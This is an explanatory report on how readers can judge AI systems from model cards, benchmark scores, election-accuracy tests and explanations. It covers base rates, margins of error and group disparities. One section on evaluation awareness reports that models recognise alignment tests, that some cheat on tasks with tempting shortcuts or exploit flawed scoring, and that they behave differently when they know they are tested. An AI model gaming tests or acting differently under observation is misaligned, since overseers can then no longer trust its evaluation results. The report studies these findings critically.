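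The most serious disparity in the results is by race. The classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images are representative, a platform that relied on the classifier alone would leave Black children less protected. A platform that knew about the disparity could lower the classifier's threshold and accept more false alarms, or add a second detection tool. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the causes, and they expect that other classifiers have similar biases.

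ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that performance is weaker for the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. A video platform would therefore have to run its own trial before using it. ROOST makes free safety software and connected the classifier to it at launch. One of Rodriguez's co-authors, Camille François, works at ROOST, and another, Margaret Mitchell, led the original model card proposal, so both had reasons to welcome the card. Rodriguez's article is good evidence of what a platform could do with the card, but it was published eight days after the card's release, too early to show that any platform had made a better decision.

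### Why a reader also needs the base rate

Even when a card reports a high detection rate and a very low false-alarm rate, most of the flags on a real platform can be wrong. How many are wrong also depends on the base rate, the share of all images that are actually targets.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 image in 10,000 is a target, and that a classifier detects 90% of targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of other images. A million uploads will contain 100 targets, of which the classifier flags 90. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless images. Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, or about 8%. In general:

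share of flags that are correct = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [(detection rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

The same classifier gives very different results at other base rates:

| Share of images that are targets | Correct flags per million images | False flags per million images | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
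| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

Developers often test classifiers on sets with many targets because they need plenty of examples to measure detection. The top row shows what a reader might see in such a test, and the bottom row shows what might happen on an ordinary photo-sharing site. ROOST notes that OpenAI explains this difference in its card.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what the platform does with a flag. If it sends flagged images to reviewers, they would look at 1,090 images instead of a million and find 90 of the 100 targets. But if every image came from a different user and the platform suspended everyone with a flagged image, it would suspend about 11 innocent people for each guilty one.

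Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the detection rate to 70% and the false alarm rate to 0.01%. The classifier then makes 170 flags, of which 41% are correct, but it misses 30 targets instead of 10. A platform with few reviewers might have to accept the additional misses, while one with more reviewers would probably keep the lower threshold.

Early results for OpenAI's classifier also differ between platforms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases reportedly led to a ban. These figures measure different things, and the platforms may also have different base rates, so a third company can't expect to match either. OpenAI's comparison with its own older tool is easier to interpret because both ran on the same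 kind of traffic. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones, which nearly doubles the share of flags that are correct.

A platform can measure what share of its flags are correct by having trained reviewers check them for a few weeks. Missed targets are much harder to count. In the first example, 10 targets remain among nearly a million unflagged images, so reviewers would have to look through about 100,000 images to find one. Most platforms will therefore have to take the detection rate from the developer's card, which makes the separate figures for each group especially valuable.

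### How much developers disclose

The average score on the Stanford-based Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. The index covers companies that build foundation models, which are large models that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies against 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of an adequate disclosure. Of the 100, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, and the rest concern the model itself and what happens after its release.

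Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for reports on their practices and scored 13 of the companies. For six that did not supply a report, they gathered public information themselves. The average score was 40.7 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

The 17-point fall reflects several changes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced or tightened many indicators to make sure that disclosures were useful, and scored four companies for the first time. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. This drop in participation matters because companies had used their 2024 reports to disclose information for the first time.

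Some of the fall still reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower, including Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37. The other two, IBM and Writer, scored higher despite the stricter standard, so the new indicators can't account for the whole fall.

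Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Six, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Most published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which affects how readers should interpret the scores.

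IBM received 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each received 14. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and the other ten average about 30. Business customers may be better placed than the public to insist on documentation before they pay. IBM's score is strong evidence that a company that builds such models can disclose this much.

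A high score does not guarantee that a particular reader can use what a company discloses. A company could score well for disclosing its energy use and labour practices, which matter to other people but do not help a deployer predict errors.

### Whether readers understand documentation

There is little evidence about readers of documentation, and some of it predates today's system cards. In a 2022 interview study of documentation writers, Amy Heger and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners at one large technology company to answer a standard set of questions about their datasets. The practitioners often struggled to identify what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. They also didn't see how the questions related to preventing harm, which was a main reason for asking them. A completed form can therefore omit the information its readers most need.

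Designers are among those readers because they decide how a product presents a model to its users. For *Designerly Understanding* (2023), Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues interviewed 23 user-experience designers and gave them a design task involving a pre-trained model. The researchers identified what the designers wanted to understand about the model and why, and concluded that designers need help understanding a model's limitations, including ways to probe the model as well as read about it. Like Heger's study, this one can reveal needs and difficulties but can't show that better documentation leads to better products.

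Ventura and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of disclosure on trust, in their skin-lesion experiment. Participants did not read a model card. They received an introduction to the system before rating the 15 assessments. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas of the image that had influenced the result. Five groups received different introductions:

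- no example assessments
- two examples in which the system was confident
- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one confident and one unconfident example
- one of each, plus a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the assessment even though the lesion was the same

On a five-point check of whether the warning had registered, the group that saw it averaged 3.99, compared with 3.40 for the others. The researchers then measured how far people's ratings were from six benchmarks of the system's performance, such as its accuracy. The group with the warning differed reliably from the group with no examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no reliable difference once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand.

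Even the positive result is limited evidence for warnings. The last two groups saw the same kinds of example and differed only in the warning, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. The effect may come from the examples and the warning together. The warning was also about photographs in general and did not identify which of the 15 assessments were wrong, so it could have made people more cautious overall but gave them little help in telling right assessments from wrong ones.

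Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases a person received explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, and the introduction about 3%. But part of this difference comes from how calibration is measured. Someone who rates their trust at 70% for every assessment will be well calibrated on a set where the system is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it is right half the time, without noticing anything about the cases. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction about 5%.

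The participants did not make decisions about a real lesion or choose between systems, so their ratings can't show whether reading about a system's limits would help a hospital choose a better system or help a patient know when to see a doctor.

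## What published evaluation results tell a reader

A hospital that knows a system can fail still needs to know how often. Published test results are the obvious place to look. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score describes how one system did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions, and anyone who bases a decision on it assumes four more things:

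- the benchmark measures the ability in its name
- it has enough questions to keep luck from mattering much
- the testers ran the system in the form that the reader will use
- the reader's own questions resemble those in the test

Several groups tested chatbots on questions about the American midterm elections of November 2026, and their results include examples of each assumption going wrong.

### What the test measures

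According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company's Claude Sonnet 4.6 model responded appropriately to 99.8% of 600 prompts about elections. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 150 voters' questions to the same model in English for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research nonprofit. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, they rated 64% of the model's answers accurate and complete.

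These results don't conflict. Half of Anthropic's prompts were harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and half were legitimate ones, such as for campaign material. The model passed by refusing the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones. Anthropic describes this as a test of whether Claude follows its election policy, but a voter who saw only the percentage could easily mistake it for the chance of getting the right registration deadline. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in response to 95% of questions about the midterms. Searching should help, but a model can still find an outdated page or misread a current one. The ISD researchers got their 64% with web search switched on.

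Researchers call a test valid for an ability if its scores reflect that ability. A model may reproduce an answer from its training data that it could not have worked out, and developers disclose too little about those data for readers to rule this out. Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how well a model answers everyday questions, such as those about voting rules, which usually come without options to choose from. On a test with four options, a model that can answer 80% of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score about 85%, because a quarter of its random picks will be right.

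The scoring rule can change a result as much as the questions do. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 questions on politics and other news to four chatbots. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI products on 63 close races, commissioned by Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit Gardner founded. It gives separate rates for answers that were wrong and answers that could mislead a voter. In both tests, the same answers produced a high failure rate and a much lower one, depending on how they were scored.

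| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, election questions, in Bloomberg Government | Any fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, election questions, in Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English voting questions | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English voting questions | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
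| Gardner, October questions on voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Gardner, October questions on voting logistics | Could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |

The tests used different questions and models, so the table can't show whether chatbots improved between May and October. It does show why there is no single error rate for chatbots on elections. Someone deciding whether to double-check a polling date needs the narrow measures, while an editor deciding whether to let a chatbot summarise a campaign has more reason to care about bias and sources.

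### How far luck can move a score

Even a valid test uses only some of the questions it could have used. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error (SE) measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 85% of 500 questions right, that is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500), or about 0.016. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points either way, so the model's accuracy on the whole pool of questions the test was drawn from could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 88%. With 100 questions the margin would be about 7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so going from 500 to 2,000 would reduce it to about 1.6 points.

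The ISD researchers asked each model 150 questions in English, so the margin of error for Sonnet 4.6's score of 64% is nearly 8 points either way. Three other models scored between 61% and 66%, so the ranking of these four is not a good basis for choosing among them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored clearly higher, at 89%, but its lead over Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 84%, could be due to chance.

The true margins are probably wider than the formula gives. Seven of the 15 questions for each state were the same in all ten, and a model that gets one of them wrong for Ohio may well get it wrong for Utah. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, although a model can give different answers to the same question. De la Fuente and colleagues advise readers to treat the differences as indicative rather than exact.

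The standard error formula breaks down for a perfect score, where it gives zero. By a common rule of thumb, a system that never fails in n independent tries could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 100% on the company's 600 election prompts. Only 300 of those were harmful requests, so the result is compatible with the model complying with up to 1% of such requests, which would matter for a product that receives thousands of them.

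Comparing two models is easier when both have answered the same questions. Suppose model A gets 85% of 500 questions right and model B gets 82%, as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 400 | 25 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 65 |

If each model had answered a separate set of 500 questions, the standard errors would combine to about 0.023. The 3-point lead would have a margin of 4.6 points, and B might really be the better model. But on a shared set, the 465 questions on which the models did equally well can't favour either one. Only the other 35 separate them, and A won 25 of those. With b and c as the numbers of questions that only A and only B got right, the standard error of the difference is:

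SE of difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This comes to about 0.012, which gives a margin of 2.3 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be luck. The margin shrinks this much because the two models mostly got the same questions wrong. If A alone had been right on 90 questions and B alone on 75, the lead would still be 3 points, but the margin would be 5.

This calculation requires the results for each question, or at least the four counts in the table, so a reader can't do it with only two published percentages.

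### Averages that hide a failing group

A precise average score can still mislead the people for whom it is least accurate. Suppose a council in Wales tests two chatbots on 1,000 questions from residents, 950 in English and 50 in Welsh.

| | Right in English | Right in Welsh | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 874 of 950 (92%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 894 of 1,000 (89.4%) |
| Chatbot B | 836 of 950 (88%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |

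A council that compared only the totals would choose chatbot A, which gets most Welsh questions wrong. The original model card proposal recommended reporting results separately for each group, which is called disaggregated evaluation. Separate results would let the council weigh A's higher total against its poor results in Welsh. The council could still choose either chatbot, or use A for English and B for Welsh.

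Luck affects results more when a group is small. With only 50 questions in Welsh, the margin of error around A's 40% is about 14 points, which still rules out anything close to 92%. If the council also wanted results for Welsh-speaking pensioners who ask about parking, it might have only two or three questions. To get reliable results for a small group, a tester has to collect extra questions from that group rather than rely on the few in a general sample.

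In the ISD study's election tests, 71% of the six models' answers to English questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of their answers to the same questions in Spanish. The drop was 7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but more than 20 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two models, which performed similarly in English, were therefore far apart in Spanish.

In the test that Gardner describes, the products failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, whether through a refusal, an error or no response, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An accuracy measure that counted only completed answers would not show this difference. Refusing to answer is less dangerous than giving a wrong deadline, provided the voter then looks elsewhere.

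### Whether the testers used the same product

ISD tested five of its six models through APIs, which let software send questions to a model directly. Consumer apps can add instructions, filters and election safeguards that an API leaves out. For example, when someone asks about polling places on Claude's own website, a banner directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. A voter who got a wrong deadline there would also have a link to a better source, which ISD's 64% figure doesn't reflect. The figure applies more directly to a company that builds its own voting assistant on the API, because its customers won't see the banner either.

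Meta offered no comparable API, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand. Meta's 61% is therefore a score for a consumer product, while the other scores are for models with web search attached. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that ranking all six in one table hides this difference.

Every question also began a new conversation, with no memory of the user. Real users ask follow-up questions, which may expose an error or lead the model to agree with a mistaken belief. The study's more encouraging finding, that the models usually refuted false claims about elections, could be particularly affected. No model affirmed more than 4% of the misleading claims put to it in English in a single exchange, but a user who keeps arguing might get a different result.

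Organisations can avoid much of this problem by testing the finished product themselves, as the Government Digital Service did with GOV.UK Chat. An ordinary user can't run many such tests and depends on outside testers, who may have access only to the API.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also differ from real use because the model can detect that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never showing such awareness to nearly matching American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario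 was probably fictional.

AISI treats evaluation awareness as a problem for testing because models may recognise a test and then change their behaviour. But a model can also suspect a test without behaving differently, so researchers have to measure both the recognition and any change in behaviour, and the evidence so far is mixed.

One experiment found that a model cheated less when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models would cheat on a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so peralice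 calls the findings tentative.

Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than its closest rival on a wider set of tasks designed to catch cheating. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice suspects that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Claude Opus 5.5 does. A buyer who relied on the tests designed to catch cheating would probably expect the model to be more honest on other tasks than it is.

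OpenAI researchers found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). Six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. In the tests, an agent (a model that acts by itself) came across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and had to decide what to do. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed the results substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

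This may help explain the disagreement. The line added to Fable 5.2's prompt revealed both that the model was being tested and what the test measured. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might push past a warning that it would heed in real use. Its test scores could then make it look more dangerous than it is, while a model that correctly identifies what is being tested could look safer than it is.

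Developers' reports don't yet let readers correct for either error. In Anthropic's automated audits, a judge scores each transcript for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to count, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Readers who know only that the scores may be biased can trust them less, but can't adjust them for the bias.

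AISI has responded by making tests harder to recognise, using a tool that simulates realistic working environments. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, addresses the problem more directly, but usually requires records that only the developer has.

### What published results leave out

Many published scores lack the details a reader needs to examine any of these assumptions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines about 102,000 results (101,843 in the abstract, 101,955 in the main text) from leaderboards, testing tools and contributors into a single database covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

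The database replaces a bare score with a path of five levels. The claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, for example, becomes:

| Level | What it identifies | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, where there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | A particular set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
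| Split | A part of the benchmark, such as one subject | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The rule for turning answers into a score | Accuracy |

With the full path, a reader can see that the near-perfect score comes from one part of one benchmark. Two companies that both advertise a result "on MATH" may have used different parts of it.

Reuel and colleagues then checked whether the settings needed to repeat the tests had been reported. They counted 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a particular path to a metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic setting. For most benchmarks, they looked for only the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer, which can lower a score if it cuts the model off before it reaches its answer. For tests of agents, they also looked for details such as the limits on the run.

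The 96.5% of scores with missing settings aren't necessarily wrong. A developer may have published the settings in a document that the database didn't capture, and even knowing two settings wouldn't guarantee an identical result. A comparison within the database is more revealing. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, it has results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings for these pairs, and developers supplied 0.0%.

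Independent checks are also rare. Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, which could be the developer or an outsider. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported on the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold.

The 181 groups are a tiny and probably untypical part of the database, so the finding does not show that half of all published scores would fail a second test. People may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the result. The rate also depends heavily on what is counted. Among all the pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2% showed a difference above the threshold. The threshold is also the same for every benchmark, however few questions it has. On a benchmark of 100 questions, 5 percentage points is five answers, and if a model's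 answers vary between runs, its score could change by that much. The finding is a good reason to look for a second source before an important decision, but it does not give a good estimate of how often the first source is wrong.

The benchmarks themselves were also thinly documented. The typical benchmark had three of the 28 fields that the researchers looked for (10.7%). The score was filled in, but the fields that would help a reader interpret it were often empty. Part of this gap may come from the database, which had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

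*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, proposes that developers summarise their results on a short form. It reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and concludes that reports are hard to reproduce, find, understand or hold anyone accountable for. The form lists the languages and kinds of input tested, and gives the benchmark, metric and prompting method beside each score. It also has sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments.

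The prompting method can affect a score a great deal, because a model often does better after seeing worked examples. On the sample card for OLMo 2, an open model, the score of 85.1 on a test of school maths came from prompts that contained eight examples, which a user who types a single question does not provide.

Dhar and colleagues filled in their sample cards from what developers had already published, leaving blanks where they found nothing. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, lists 63 languages and eleven capability tests but no safety results or outside assessments. Someone reading the original report might miss this omission, but the empty boxes on the card make it obvious. They mean that a deployer would have to run the tests or find someone who had, not that the model is unsafe.

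### From a score to the reader's own task

A reader with a full account of the test still has to judge whether it resembles their own task. ISD chose ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the models it tested may do better in states with stable rules. It drew its questions from consultation with election officials. The questions behind Gardner's figures used the exact wording of popular Google searches, which is closer to how people type but leaves out the personal details that someone might give a chatbot. A voter with an unusual problem, such as a recent move between states, could not learn from either set of questions how far to trust an answer.

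People can supplement a published score with their own experience of a model. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested how laypeople combine the two. Participants made predictions, saw a model's predictions and could then change their own. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected how often they switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. The effect of the stated accuracy also depended on the accuracy they observed.

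Giving weight to both a published score and personal experience is sensible, but the right balance depends on how much a person has seen of the system. A system that is right 85% of the time will get 14 or fewer out of 20 questions right about 7% of the time, so a poor result on a person's first 20 questions is weak evidence against a score from 500. But those 20 questions come from the person's own work, so they may be the better guide, despite being so few, if the benchmark covers different work.

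A person's own questions can also mislead them, because they have to guess what a right answer to one question implies about the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), using questions from 79 tasks in two large benchmarks. People saw whether a model had answered one question correctly and judged how it would do on another. They generalised in consistent, predictable ways.

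Those habits did not always suit language models. A person who can solve a hard physics problem can nearly always do simple arithmetic, but a model that solves the same problem may still get the arithmetic wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. A stronger model's successes can encourage people to trust it with questions it will get wrong, while a weaker model's obvious failures put them off. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so that comparison is out of date, but people can still make the same mistake when a model's successes give them no reason to expect its errors.

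## Explanations, sources and evidence for individual answers

To judge whether an AI system's answer is right, a user needs information about that particular answer, such as an account of how the system reached it, an argument for it, or a link to the evidence. For example, a voter who gets a deadline from a chatbot can't tell whether it is correct from the chatbot's score on a thousand voting questions. Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of how the whole model works global.

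### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose an AI system recommends that a caseworker refuse a benefits claim. The caseworker might have several questions, and each calls for a different kind of explanation.

| Kind | The reader's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input most influenced the output? | The claimant's savings counted most, then their working hours |
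| Counterfactual | What change to the input would have changed the output? | With savings £2,000 lower, the system would have recommended approval |
| Similar examples | Which known cases resemble this one? | Three earlier claims with similar savings, all unsuccessful |
| Written justification | What reasons support the output? | "The claimant's savings are above the limit for this benefit" |
| Link to a source | Where can I check it? | The regulation that sets the limit |

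Feature attribution is the most common kind of explanation in experiments, often shown by highlighting the words that most affected the output. One way to calculate it is to delete a word and measure how much the output changes. If a model gives a film review a 90% chance of being positive, and this falls to 60% without the word "wowed", the word scores 30 points. Another method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behavior on inputs close to the one being explained.

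Explanations that score each word separately can miss how words interact. Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a model that checks a claim against a document. The model's answer may depend on the same name appearing in both, which a score for each word does not show.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

Sun distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects how the model really reached its output, plausible if it makes sense to the reader, and useful if it helps the reader achieve a goal. (A model's step-by-step reasoning raises the question of faithfulness in a form of its own.)

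An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. A large linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a full list of its weights is a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could follow thousands of numbers. In the law school test experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, which comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the explanations were plausible but unrelated to how the AI had chosen its answers. The researchers found no automatic method that produced reasonable explanations, so one of them wrote the explanations by hand, using a test-preparation book for the right answers and composing an equally fluent argument for each wrong one.

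An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a way out and draws a path to the exit. Anyone can trace the path and see that it works, even if the AI found the answer in some other way.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with explanations produced after the fact. Such an explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would already be understandable and need no separate explanation. The two must therefore differ, which makes the explanation either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Afroogh and colleagues accept that these tools have other uses, such as debugging, but to build trust they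 would rather have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

Their argument shows that such an explanation can't match the model in every respect, but it may still be right about what matters to the reader. A caseworker who learns that savings decided the recommendation may have all they need. Expert certification has the same weakness as a benchmark score, because it covers the whole system and does not identify which answers are wrong.

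### Whether explanations expose errors

The usual argument is that explanations calibrate trust because wrong answers tend to come with visibly bad explanations, and people will read those explanations and reject the answers. If all of this holds, people will follow the system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

Early experiments seemed to support this, because people who received an AI's advice with explanations did better than people working alone. But Bansal and colleagues noticed that in each of these studies, the AI alone did better than people using it. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations could have raised scores in such a study just by persuading people to follow the AI more often.

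Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people. In one task, participants decided whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of them, and people working alone were right on 82%. Participants earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by always following the AI. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighting on the words or sentences behind the recommendation.

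The group without highlighting scored 89%, better than either the people or the AI alone. The group that saw highlighting for the recommended answer scored 88%. Explanations were not significantly better than confidence scores on book reviews or the law school questions either. On both the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and people had found the arguments for wrong answers convincing too.

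Book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved accuracy by about 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were probably easier to see.

The researchers also tried showing evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed its uncertain recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one to benefit.

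Fok and Weld offer two reasons why explanations like these so rarely help. First, an AI can give a sensible-looking explanation for a wrong answer. In their example, a film review praises the special effects at length but ends by calling the film terrible, and an AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. Second, an answer can be correct even when the AI's reason for it is bad. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious, but the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

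### Whether people notice what an explanation shows

Even an explanation that contains the cause of an error helps only if people notice that cause. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They showed people the model itself, so there was no doubt that the explanation was faithful.

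In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York, most of them with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. About half of the people with each model saw its formula, and the rest saw only its predictions. Every group with a model saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

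People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better by accepting the model's price than by adjusting it.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. The formula showed the cause of the error, but on average people who saw the formula corrected the estimate less than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

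The disadvantage of seeing the formula seems to have come from too much information on the screen. In the fourth experiment, it essentially disappeared for participants who also saw a note pointing out apartments with unusual layouts. The formula had helped people understand the model, but they needed the note to notice what was odd about the apartment.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than people who saw a formula in the first two experiments. Thinking about the apartment first may have made its strange layout more obvious.

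### Making people answer first

Doctors sometimes use checklists or deliberate pauses to avoid settling on a diagnosis too quickly. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted this idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

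Some people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
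| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people also made less use of good advice. On questions the AI got right, people answered about 72% correctly when advice appeared at once and about 67% with cognitive forcing, as calculated from the averages in the table.

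The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over simply making them wait. No group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment can't show what effect the explanations had.

The AI's mistakes should have been fairly easy to catch. They happened when it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Comparing that list with the photograph would have taken only a few seconds and shown that, say, the bread was missing. Most people who saw the advice straight away evidently didn't do this.

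People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and people who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction might pick one that leads to more errors. The benefits were uneven. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, it rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. Both groups clearly improved at choosing the ingredient to remove.

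### The cost of checking

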